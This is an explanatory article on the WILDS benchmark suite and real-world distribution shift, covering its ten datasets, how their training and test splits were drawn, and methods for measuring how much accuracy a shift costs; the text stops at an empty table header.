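# WILDS and real-world distribution shift benchmarks: measuring robustness when the degree of shift cannot be controlled

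## What distribution shift is and why benchmarks turned to real data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it later handles. It is a common reason why models perform worse in use than they did in development. Researchers measure this drop with benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed split between training and test data and an agreed scoring method, so that different groups can compare their models. WILDS, first released in December 2020, is a suite of ten such datasets, whose shifts come from real differences between hospitals, cameras, countries, users and other sources of data.

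One of the ten datasets is for detecting tumours. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals in the Netherlands into small square patches. They trained a neural network on patches from three of the hospitals to judge whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. The network was right on 93.2% of other patches from those three hospitals, 84.9% of patches from a fourth hospital and 70.3% of patches from the fifth. Guessing would score 50%.

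Hospitals stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and the colours vary between laboratories. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on similar slides that found staining to be the main source of variation between hospitals. Neither of the two lower figures estimates the loss at a typical new hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they used the fourth to decide when to stop training, which biases its result upward. The 70.3% is also an average over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

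Newer networks still have this problem. Developers of pathology software now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained by others on many tissue images. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of these models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them, though some were much more robust than others. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind part of the work, reported in June 2026 that the hospital a slide came from can be predicted from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. Corrections applied after training reduced such errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

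### The basic terms

Most machine learning assumes that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. The usual procedure ensures this. As the Stanford AI Lab describes it in its introduction to WILDS, a researcher collects some data, splits it at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. A random split of patches from three hospitals puts all three hospitals in both the training and test sets. The resulting score, such as the 93.2% above, is an in-distribution (ID) score. Scores at the fourth and fifth hospitals are out-of-distribution (OOD) because the data there has shifted from the training distribution.

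A domain is a labelled source of data that researchers treat as its own distribution. In the tumour task, each hospital is a domain. In other WILDS tasks, a domain may be one camera trap (a motion-triggered wildlife camera), one country or one product reviewer.

The network in the tumour example learned by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is the standard way to train a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set it out as follows. Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ that puts a number on how wrong one prediction is, ERM looks for the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss:

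$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This formula does not include the hospital, so a model can learn any pattern that lowers the average loss, even one that holds only in the training hospitals. If the tumour patches in the training data were slightly pinker than the healthy ones, the model could lower its loss by using pinkness, which might not predict tumours at another hospital. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but may fail elsewhere.

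### Training and test data as mixtures of domains

Koh and colleagues describe every WILDS dataset with one piece of notation. There are $D$ domains, numbered 1 to $D$, and each domain $d$ has a fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs and answers. The training distribution is a weighted mixture of these, and so is the test distribution:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

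The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$, and the weights in each mixture sum to 1. In this notation, a shift is a change in the weights. The learning algorithm receives the domain label of every example during training. Whether the model also receives it at test time depends on the application.

In domain generalization, the training and test mixtures have no domains in common. With three hospitals, A, B and C, training on equal parts of A and B gives the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), and testing at C gives (0, 0, 1). Models are usually scored by their average performance on the test data. Because $P_C$ could be any distribution, nothing in the notation limits how badly a model can do at C. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a method for this setting therefore has to assume that something stays the same across training and test domains, and that different methods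 assume different things. Koh and colleagues keep the problem manageable by choosing test domains that resemble the training ones. For example, they test models trained on data from some hospitals on data from other hospitals, and do the same with camera traps.

In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. Suppose 90% of the training patches come from hospital A and 10% from hospital B, and the model is right 95% of the time at A and 60% at B. Its accuracy on data mixed like the training data is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5%. On an even mixture it falls to 77.5%, and on B alone to 60%. It cannot fall below 60% on any mixture of the two, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts. Researchers therefore usually score subpopulation shift by accuracy on the worst domain, which is a lower bound for every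 mixture of the same domains. The bound holds only while each $P_d$ stays the same, so hospital B counts as a new domain if it buys a new scanner.

Some tasks combine domain generalization and subpopulation shift. In the WILDS task on satellite images, each domain is a combination of the year an image was taken and the region of the world it shows. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later, so training includes images of Africa but none from the domain (2017, Africa). The task is therefore domain generalization over time and subpopulation shift over regions. One model that Koh and colleagues trained reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, and the lower figure is its score. Some cases don't fit either definition well, such as a test domain that appears only very rarely in training.

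The right setting depends more on the application than on the data. Koh and colleagues use unseen domains for tasks where new camera traps go up or new customers sign up all the time, or where surveying another country is expensive. They use subpopulation shift for detecting toxic comments, because the training data includes comments that mention minority groups, but only in small numbers.

### Type and degree

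The mixture notation shows which domains go into training and testing, and in what proportion, but not how far apart the domains are. Hospital C might differ from A and B only in using a slightly stronger dye, or it might differ in every respect, and the weights would be (0, 0, 1) either way.

We also need to distinguish a shift's type from its degree. The type is what changes between training and test, such as the staining, the amount of noise in an image, or the presence of snow. The degree is how much it changes. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) corrupted ordinary photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Going from snow to fog changes the type, while going from light snow to heavy snow changes the degree.

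Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, define the degree of a shift by its rank. They take a set of domains that differ by one type of shift, number the unshifted domain 0, and number the rest upwards from mildest to most severe. Only the order of the numbers matters, so level 4 noise need not be twice as strong as level 2 noise, and a level 3 blur is not meaningfully equal to a level 3 snowfall.

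By this definition, the tumour detector's scores of 93.2%, 84.9% and 70.3% do not trace the effect of increasing amounts of one shift, because hospitals can differ in patients and scanners as well as in dyes. Judging by eye that the fifth hospital looks the most distinctive does not rank all of them along a single type of shift. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of WILDS and most other benchmarks. Each test domain shifts the data in a different direction, with no intermediate steps, so the degree of shift is largely fixed.

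A fixed shift, whose degree came with the data, yields one accuracy figure per test domain. To draw an accuracy curve, with accuracy plotted against the degree of one type of shift, an evaluator has to be able to set the degree. (Koh and colleagues use the word "type" differently, for domain generalization and subpopulation shift themselves.)

### The tests before WILDS

By 2020 researchers had many tests in which they could control some aspect of the shift. For the most artificial of these, described in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a model that recognised every digit could score only 75%. Finally they coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label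 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

In training, colour therefore predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, and ERM relied on it. The network scored 87.4% on the training domains but only 17.1% on the test domain, far worse than chance. On the same task in greyscale, test-domain accuracy was 73.0%. The cause of the drop is known because Arjovsky and colleagues built the link between colour and label into the data, and anyone can set its strength to any value. Few tests on real data allow the cause to be identified this clearly.

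Other tests recombined existing images. In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) assembled PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven categories, including dogs, guitars and houses, and four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. The evaluator trains a model on three styles and tests it on the fourth. Evaluators can choose the type of shift but not its degree, because PACS has nothing halfway between a cartoon and a photo. With Hendrycks and Dietterich's damaged photographs, they could choose both.

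Datasets with shifts between real sources also existed before 2020. Koh and colleagues list older ones for tagging parts of speech, judging sentiment and classifying land cover, which had dropped out of wide use partly because they were much smaller than modern datasets. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a test collection that included camera-trap photographs alongside the recoloured digits and PACS. They noticed that when domains are constructed, researchers know beforehand which features will carry over. Anyone who knows that the test consists of rotated digits can train on them and do well, so DomainBed forbids using such knowledge on the constructed tasks but allows it on the others.

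### The case for real shifts

Koh and colleagues call these tests important testbeds and did not set out to replace them. A well-defined, isolated shift lets a researcher study, for example, how much an image classifier depends on the background behind an object. But they objected that such shifts need not resemble what a model encounters in use. They also had evidence that robustness to one shift often fails to carry over to another. For example, one training method helped on a standard image dataset but did harm on satellite images.

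WILDS judges a benchmark's realism on three counts, which are the data, the task with its score, and the split between training and test. It finds that most earlier image benchmarks fall short on the split. Its example is a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only at night. The photographs are real and the task matters, but a sensible developer would include night-time images in the training set, so failure on this test is weak evidence about detectors in actual use. A split between hospitals is more realistic, because developers of medical software do train on data from a few hospitals and deploy at others.

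The objection is hard to dispute for red and green digits, but it is open to argument for PACS. The paper that introduced PACS had defended the dataset as the more practical choice. It argued that photographs are plentiful, so a developer who needs a model for another sort of photograph can usually collect some, whereas there may never be enough sketches, or enough paintings in a given style, to train on. For someone who has to recognise sketches, PACS is a realistic test. Koh and colleagues also selected the shifts in WILDS, keeping only real ones that caused a substantial drop in performance, so the suite cannot show how often real shifts do harm.

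A year later, the same concern arose in unsupervised domain adaptation, where methods can use unlabelled data from the test domain, which domain generalization forbids. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) found that researchers were mostly testing these methods on shifts from photographs to sketches, or from one set of digit images to another. They added unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and did not change the labelled data or the evaluation metrics.

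Real data give researchers less control over distribution shift than synthetic data do. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to tell women from men using photographs of older women and younger men. Researchers can select the photographs by age, but they cannot keep skin tone and everything else even, as they could with a synthetic dataset. Koh and colleagues could use the fifth hospital to show that a tumour detector loses accuracy on slides of the kind it might really receive, but they could not vary the size of the difference in the slides as collected to see where the loss begins.

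## The ten WILDS tasks and how their splits were drawn

Koh and colleagues built WILDS by selecting datasets that specialists in medicine, ecology, chemistry and other fields had already collected. They substantially modified most of them, often by changing the training and test splits.

Koh and colleagues chose the ten WILDS tasks by three criteria. First, the shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models. Second, the split and the metric had to match a real use of the model, and the team consulted experts in each field about both. Third, the training data had to cover several domains and record the domain of every example. They call this last criterion "potential leverage" and argue that no model can cope with arbitrary shifts, so a fair test has to provide some evidence about what varies. For example, a model trained on slides from three hospitals may learn which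 features differ between hospitals, which it could not learn from the slides of only one.

This ruled out some important applications. In the talk *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, David, Kundaje and colleagues gave the example of speech recognition across demographic groups, where they had trouble finding natural speech training data from a diverse enough set of speakers.

The table lists the ten datasets. "Both" in the last column means that the task combines domain generalization with subpopulation shift.

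| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Number of domains | Examples | Metric | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a tissue slide | Tumour or not | Hospital | 5 | 455,954 | Average accuracy | Domain generalization |
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo | One of 182 species labels | Camera trap | 323 | 203,029 | Macro F1 | Domain generalization |
| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 building or land-use types | Year and region | 16 years × 5 regions | 141,696 | Accuracy in the worst region | Both |
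| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Index of household wealth | Country, and urban or rural | 23 countries × 2 | 19,669 | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Both |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | One of 1,139 genetic treatments | Experimental batch | 51 | 125,510 | Average accuracy | Domain generalization |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Graph of a molecule | Results of 128 biological tests | Scaffold (group of similar structures) | 120,084 | 437,929 | Average precision, averaged over tests | Domain generalization |
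| GlobalWheat | Photo of a wheat field | Boxes around wheat heads | Imaging session | 47 | 6,515 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | Domain generalization |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic identity mentioned | 16 groups (8 identities × 2 labels) | 448,000 | Accuracy on the worst group | Subpopulation shift |
| Amazon | Product review | 1 to 5 stars | Reviewer | 3,920 | 539,502 | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Both |
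| Py150 | Python code | Next token (word or symbol) | Code repository | 8,421 | 150,000 files | Accuracy on class and method names | Both |

Most of the datasets have a training set, a validation set and a test set, plus extra in-distribution (ID) sets from the training domains. Developers use validation data to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. In every task with unseen test domains, the out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set comes from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. A developer can therefore tune a model for unfamiliar hospitals or cameras without looking at the ones in the test set.

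How the test domains were chosen affects what a score means. In iWildCam, the test cameras were picked at random, so the score estimates how well a model would do on another camera from the same pool. Camelyon17 has a single test hospital, chosen because it was unusual, and the score describes performance only at that hospital.

### Hospitals: Camelyon17

In the tumour-detection task, the shift is mainly one of staining, and developers of diagnostic software are the people who face it.

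The slides come from a 2017 research challenge to determine how far each patient's breast cancer had spread. The challenge's training and test sets both included all five hospitals, so there was no shift between hospitals. Pathologists had outlined the tumours on only 50 of the 1,000 slides, and Koh and colleagues used those 50, ten from each hospital.

Each slide is cut into overlapping patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch's label depends only on its central square of 32 by 32 pixels, and these central squares never overlap. A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel of its central square lies inside a tumour outline, and as normal if the square contains no tumour and is at least 20% normal tissue. The dataset excludes patches that meet neither condition, which are mostly empty background.

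Most tissue on a slide is healthy, so a model that always predicted "normal" would score well on the raw patches. Koh and colleagues therefore balanced the classes by keeping nearly every tumour patch and drawing normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both in each split. This makes accuracy a sensible metric but the data somewhat less realistic, since a pathologist's slides are not half tumour and the field often judges software by its performance on whole slides.

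The final split is as follows:

- **Training:** 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals.
- **OOD validation:** 34,904 patches from ten slides at a fourth hospital.
- **OOD test:** 85,054 patches from ten slides at the fifth.
- **ID validation:** 33,560 further patches from the same 30 slides as the training set.

The ID patches come from slides that also supplied training patches, so they are probably easier to classify than patches from new slides at the same three hospitals. Koh and colleagues did not create an ID test set. They argue that in practice nobody would have labels for only a random selection of the patches on a slide.

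With only one test hospital, a developer could easily end up tuning a method to that hospital's peculiarities, so Koh and colleagues urge developers to save the test set for the final evaluation. Developers who know about the staining can also randomly vary the colours of the training images, and earlier work had closed the performance gap on similar data with such techniques. Koh and colleagues therefore divided the public leaderboard into two tracks. The first bans colour-specific methods and requires training from scratch. The second allows both colour-specific methods and models pretrained on other images.

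### Camera traps: iWildCam

Ecologists use models to sort camera-trap photographs, and they want a model trained on photographs from existing cameras to work on those from new ones. Each camera stays in one place, so its photographs share a background, angle, vegetation and lighting. The mix of animals also changes from place to place. A model can therefore learn to associate a species with a particular clearing, which doesn't help it identify animals at a new camera.

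The photographs come from the Wildlife Conservation Society and cover several countries. There are 182 labels, one of which is "empty". About a third of the photographs contain no animal, often because something else set off the camera. The number of photographs per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 32 cameras to OOD validation (14,961 photographs), 48 to the OOD test (42,791) and the other 243 to a third group. They then divided the third group's photographs by date into a training set of 129,809, an ID validation set of 7,314 and an ID test set of 8,154. The two ID sets therefore come from the same cameras as the training set, but on different days.

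A camera trap takes photographs in short bursts of almost identical frames, so Koh and colleagues kept each burst in one set. They also removed test photographs of any species absent from the training set, since the model would have had no label for them.

The metric is macro F1, which starts from two quantities for each species. Precision, $P$, is the share of the photographs labelled by the model as that species that really show it. Recall, $R$, is the share of the photographs of that species that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

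$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The F1 score for a species is high only when both precision and recall are high. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the species in the test set, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with ten thousand.

Suppose that 98 out of 100 photographs are empty and two show a rare cat. A model that answers "empty" every time is 98% accurate. Its F1 score is 0.99 for "empty" but 0 for the cat, because it finds neither cat photograph, so its macro F1, the average of the two scores, is about 0.49. The difference matters because the species conservationists most need to track are often endangered, and therefore rare. In the real data, the standard model was right on 71.6% of photographs from the test cameras, but its macro F1 was 31.0 out of 100.

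Macro F1 also has drawbacks. A few mistakes on a species with only a handful of photographs can change the overall score. The sets also contain somewhat different species, so a difference between two macro F1 scores may partly reflect that. Some labels are also wrong, because when an animal leaves halfway through a burst, some ecologists still put its name on the empty frames that follow. Koh and colleagues note that this limits the score any model can reach, though it affects familiar and unfamiliar cameras equally.

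The original competition for the iWildCam dataset also split the data by camera but ranked entrants by average accuracy. The best entrants first ran a separate animal detector and cropped each photograph around the animal. Koh and colleagues left the detector out of their baselines because its training data is not public, which makes controlled experiments hard.

### Years and regions: FMoW

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a collection of satellite images from more than 200 countries. The model has to classify what a building or piece of land is used for, choosing from 62 categories such as shopping mall, road bridge and school. Governments and aid organisations could use such a model to track development or map populations. They would have to train it on past images and run it on new ones, taken after towns have grown and new satellites have entered service. They would also need it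 to work in places with little training data.

Koh and colleagues separated the data by date:

- **Training:** 76,863 images from before 2013.
- **OOD validation:** 19,915 images from 2013 to 2015.
- **OOD test:** 22,108 images from 2016 onwards.
- **ID validation and ID test:** 11,483 and 11,327 images from before 2013.

Training, validation and test images also come from different coordinates, so a model cannot score by remembering a particular building. The ID and OOD test sets may show the same place at different times. (The paper's overview gives 523,846 examples for this dataset, which is the size of the full colour collection. The labelled splits add up to the 141,696 in the table.)

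All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in every set, with Africa and Oceania contributing the fewest images. The score is the accuracy on later images from the region where the model does worst, which was always Africa in the paper's experiments. African images also show far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, so the mix of classes differs there as well as the appearance of the images.

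### Unseen countries: PovertyMap

PovertyMap involves estimating wealth from satellite images in places without recent survey data. Most African countries go at least four years between nationally representative surveys of wealth or consumption, and seven had either never held one or gone more than a decade without one. An aid agency might train a model on countries with survey data and use it elsewhere.

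PovertyMap covers 19,669 villages and urban locations in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image has eight layers. Seven come from Landsat, at 30 metres per pixel, and the eighth shows how bright the area is at night. The label is a wealth index calculated from what surveyed households own. To protect privacy, the survey organisers shifted the recorded locations by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 10 in the countryside, but the true location usually falls within the image.

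The visible signs of wealth can differ between countries. Researchers have used metal and thatched roofs to tell richer households from poorer ones in Kenya and Uganda, but a metal roof may not indicate the same level of wealth in another country. Healthy crops can also indicate wealth, but their appearance depends on the climate and on what farmers grow.

With only 23 countries, the result from a single split would depend heavily on which few were in the test set. The dataset is small enough to train on repeatedly, so Koh and colleagues used five different splits, or folds. In each fold, 13 or 14 countries supply about 10,000 training images, four or five others supply about 4,000 for OOD validation, and another four or five supply about 4,000 for the test. The training countries also supply two ID sets of about 1,000 images each. The reported score is an average over the five folds, and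 the spread across folds partly reflects differences in difficulty between the test countries. In most of the other tasks, the spread comes only from randomness in training.

Koh and colleagues divided the villages within the training countries at random, so the ID images may show some of the same ground as training images. This means a model can gain some ID accuracy by memorising an area. They considered this reasonable because most villages in a country with plenty of survey data will have labelled neighbours anyway. The researchers who first assembled the data had prevented such overlap.

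The metric is the Pearson correlation between the predicted wealth $\hat{y}_i$ and the surveyed wealth $y_i$, where a bar marks an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when predictions rise in a perfect straight line with the surveyed values and 0 when there is no linear relation. It measures only how well the model predicts relative wealth, so overestimating every village's wealth by the same amount does not lower the score.

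Koh and colleagues calculate $r$ separately for urban and rural places and report the lower figure. Towns are richer than the countryside in all 23 countries, so a model that only recognised towns would have a respectable overall correlation but be useless for deciding which of two villages needs more help. In the unseen countries, the standard model's correlation was 0.78 overall but 0.45 on the worse of the two groups.

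### The other six tasks

**RxRx1** consists of microscope images of human cells from the biotechnology company Recursion. The model has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received, counting no treatment as one of them. Recursion ran the same experiment in 51 batches, and the images differ slightly from batch to batch even though the company tried to hold conditions such as temperature and humidity constant. The split uses 33 batches for training, 4 for validation and 14 for testing.

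In **OGB-MolPCBA**, a drug-discovery task, the model uses a molecule's atoms and bonds to predict the results of 128 laboratory tests, such as whether the molecule binds to a particular enzyme. The training set contains the 44,930 largest groups of structurally similar molecules, and the test set contains the 43,793 smallest, which have one molecule each. Only 1.4% of the results are positive, so the metric is average precision, which is higher when the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones.

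The task in **GlobalWheat** is to draw boxes around wheat heads in overhead photographs so that crop breeders can count them. Training images come from Europe, validation images from Asia and Sudan, and test images from Australia and North America. Wheat varieties, planting density and cameras differ between these regions. Accuracy is the number of correctly boxed heads divided by the total of correctly boxed heads, missed heads and false detections. Koh and colleagues average it within each imaging session, then across sessions, so that sessions with many photographs do not dominate.

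In **CivilComments**, a model flags toxic comments for moderators of online discussions. It may learn to treat the mere mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues split the comments by article, so no article appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, but all eight identities appear in each set. They score toxic and non-toxic comments separately for every identity, because a model could be equally accurate on two groups while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The groups are based on who a comment mentions, not who wrote it, and they overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

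In **Amazon**, the model predicts a star rating from the text of a review. The training set has 1,252 reviewers, and the OOD validation and test sets each have 1,334 new reviewers. (One passage of the paper gives 5,008 training reviewers, which doesn't match the detailed splits.) The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so accuracy is at least that high for about nine reviewers in ten.

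**Py150** tests code autocompletion on GitHub repositories that are absent from training. Repositories differ in their coding conventions and the libraries they use. The metric covers only class and method names, because programmers mostly use autocompletion for these and easily predicted punctuation would otherwise inflate the score. The baseline model had already been trained on another collection of code, so Koh and colleagues made sure that repositories from that collection could appear only in the training set.

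### From seven datasets to ten

*WILDS v1.0 Release* (Sagawa, 2020) announced the first release on 14 December 2020, with seven datasets: all those in the table except Py150, GlobalWheat and RxRx1. With version 1.1, the WILDS team added results on Py150 to the paper and said it expected no further changes to the existing datasets. *WILDS v1.2 Release + ICML Announcement* (Sagawa, 2021) introduced GlobalWheat and RxRx1 on 19 July 2021, bringing the total to ten.

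Some of the original seven datasets had changed in the meantime. The first version of the paper lists 1,400,382 Amazon reviews and 217,609 iWildCam photographs, while the July 2021 version lists 539,502 and 203,029. Scores on these two tasks from the benchmark's first weeks may therefore not be comparable with later ones. Version 2.0, released in December 2021, added the unlabelled data and a separate leaderboard track for methods that use it.

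The WILDS software package is free and works with PyTorch, a common toolkit for training neural networks. Its documentation lists 2.0.0 as the latest version. The package downloads a dataset, applies the official split and supplies each example with its label and metadata, such as the camera or hospital. A developer can draw training examples at random, as ERM requires, or pick a few domains and take the same number of examples from each, which gives small domains more weight. Each dataset has its own evaluation function that calculates the official metrics, which prevents research groups from accidentally computing their scores differently. The accompanying scripts contain default models and nine training methods.

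The computing needs are modest by current standards. The labelled downloads range from 0.04 gigabytes for the molecules to 50 for FMoW, and one standard training run takes 2 to 15 hours on a single V100, an older data-centre chip. The optional unlabelled data can be much larger, at 172 gigabytes for PovertyMap. Camelyon17 is one of the two quickest datasets to train on, at about two hours, but the documentation advises against using it alone to try out new ideas because its test scores vary so much from one random starting point to the next.

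## Measuring how much accuracy a shift costs

The simplest way to measure how much accuracy a model loses to a shift is to subtract its OOD score from its ID score. On GlobalWheat, a standard model that Koh and colleagues trained scored 77.1% on new images from its European training sessions and 51.2% on sessions from Australia and North America, a difference of 25.9 points. But the two scores come from different photographs, and wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the plants grow close together. If the test fields are denser than the European ones, even a model trained on the test fields would score lower there, and the shift would not explain all of the 25.9 points.

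Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two causes with three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on one domain, the source. ST is that model's score on another domain, the target. TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Then:

$$\underbrace{SS - ST}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{TT - ST}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{SS - TT}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

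Simple subtraction gives the source drop. The target drop is the part that training on target data would have recovered.

In their example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on a second one, a difference of 15 points. If a model trained on the second domain would score 80 there, the target drop is only the 5 points between the two models. If that local model would score 70, there is no drop. Comparing one model's scores across domains can also hide a drop. A model that scores 70 on its own domain and 85 on another looks robust, but a local model might have reached 90.

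Calderon and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks. On five of them, the difference in difficulty between the source and target domains accounted for at least 75% of the variation in source drops for models trained on the task. A large source drop was therefore often a sign that the target domain was harder.

### Five in-distribution baselines

Koh and colleagues argue that the ID and OOD scores should come from the same test distribution, so that only the training data differs. This requires labelled training data from the test domains, which is often scarce. Of the five baselines they describe, only test-to-test and mixed-to-test meet this standard.

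| Baseline | Training data for the ID score | Test data for the ID score | Labelled data required from test domains | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | A whole extra training set | ID score too low if that set is smaller than the official one |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | Enough to use some for training and some for testing | ID score may be too low, because one model has to fit both |
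| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | None beyond the test set | Gap too large if the test domains are harder, too small if they are easier |
| Average | Official training set | All groups together, instead of the worst one | None beyond the test set | Gap includes chance and differences in difficulty between groups |
| Random split | Shuffled mixture of all domains | The same mixture | Little beyond the test set | Gap depends on how hard the official test set is compared with the mixture |

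WILDS does not use the test-to-test comparison for any of its datasets, because the official training sets contain most of the data and the test domains have too little to make another training set of that size.

Mixed-to-test avoids this problem by replacing some of the training examples with examples from the test domains, which keeps the training set about the same size. It also tests whether one model can fit both kinds of data. If none can, that type of model may be unable to handle the shift, however it is trained.

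The train-to-train comparison requires the least training, since one model provides both scores. It is reasonable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with the cameras in iWildCam and the code repositories in Py150. But Koh and colleagues found large differences between cameras and suggested that future work check the iWildCam gap with one of the stricter baselines.

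When the domains are less interchangeable, the train-to-train baseline can also understate the gap. On RxRx1, the cell-image task, it gives an ID score of 35.9%, while mixed-to-test gives 39.8%. The train-to-train test images include more of a rare cell type on which the model does badly. The OOD score is 29.9%, so the gap is 6.0 points with train-to-train and 9.9 points with mixed-to-test.

The average baseline, which WILDS uses for CivilComments and Amazon, has a different problem, because some group always has the lowest accuracy, even without any shift. The Amazon test set has 75 reviews from each reviewer. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, at its average of 71.9%, chance alone would put the 10th-percentile reviewer at 65.4%. The actual figure was 53.8%, so chance could account for 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average and the 10th percentile. Some reviewers may also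 write text that makes their star ratings hard to predict. For reviewers the model had seen in training, the 10th-percentile accuracy was 57.3%, only 3.5 points higher than for new reviewers.

Koh and colleagues used a random split only for OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules, to stay consistent with earlier work on it. Unlike the official test set, which contains only one-molecule groups, a random split also tests the model on molecules from large groups.

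### The wheat fields, session by session

For the mixed-to-test comparison on GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues randomly split the images from every test session in half. They put one half into the training set in place of some of the existing images and tested on the other. The model trained on this mixed set scored 63.3%, while the model trained only on European images scored 49.6% on the same test half, slightly below its 51.2% on the full test set.

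The gap is therefore 13.7 points, about half of what simple subtraction gives. Most of the other 12 or so points are probably due to harder test images. The split is approximate because a model trained only on the test regions might do better than one trained on mixed data.

The results for single sessions show how much simple subtraction can misstate the accuracy lost to a shift. The last column of this table subtracts each OOD score from the European ID score of 77.1%.

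| Test session | Mixed training | European training | Mixed-to-test gap | Gap by simple subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa, US, 20 March 2020 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 61.1 |
| Maricopa, US, 2 April 2020 | 48.9 | 17.9 | 31.0 | 59.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas, 25 May 2017 (filling stage) | 73.3 | 48.9 | 24.4 | 28.2 |
| Saskatoon, Canada, 6 June 2018 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The shift lowered the European model's accuracy more in the Kansas session than in the March session at Maricopa, although simple subtraction gives the March session the largest gap of the four. The March photographs are much harder than the Kansas ones. They have strong contrast and many wheat heads hidden under leaves, and the model did badly on them even with mixed training. In Saskatoon, the shift barely lowered accuracy.

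Koh and colleagues could not tell which factors caused most of the loss. The plants' growth stage was probably not the main factor, since the Kansas sessions covered different stages but had similar results.

Other researchers have developed ways to divide a drop by cause. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the usual two-part division. Write $L_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $L_{\text{test}}(x)$ for the model's average loss on an input $x$ in the training and test domains, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}$ for averages over the inputs in each. The change in average loss is the sum of two parts:

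$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[L_{\text{train}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[L_{\text{train}}(x)]}_{\text{different inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[L_{\text{test}}(x) - L_{\text{train}}(x)]}_{\text{different answers for the same inputs}}$$

Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of sparse wheat images and 40% of dense ones, and that 80% of images from the training region are sparse. Its error rate there is 16%. In a region where only 20% of images are sparse, the same two error rates would give an overall error rate of 34%. If the measured rate is 45%, the larger share of dense images accounts for 18 points of the increase, and the other 11 need another explanation. If density is the only recorded feature, those 11 points combine the effects of cameras, lighting and all other differences.

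The 2025 work then searches for subgroups with especially large losses, after an expert has set the smallest group and the smallest loss worth finding. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds a third part to the division, for poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. This matters for images from a new hospital or field, because $L_{\text{train}}(x)$ may be impossible to estimate from training data that contains no similar inputs.

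### The gaps that WILDS reported in 2021

This table shows the results for standard ERM training from the July 2021 version of the WILDS paper. The last column shows the gap from a second baseline where Koh and colleagues ran one.

| Dataset | ID baseline | ID score | OOD score | Gap | Gap with a second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
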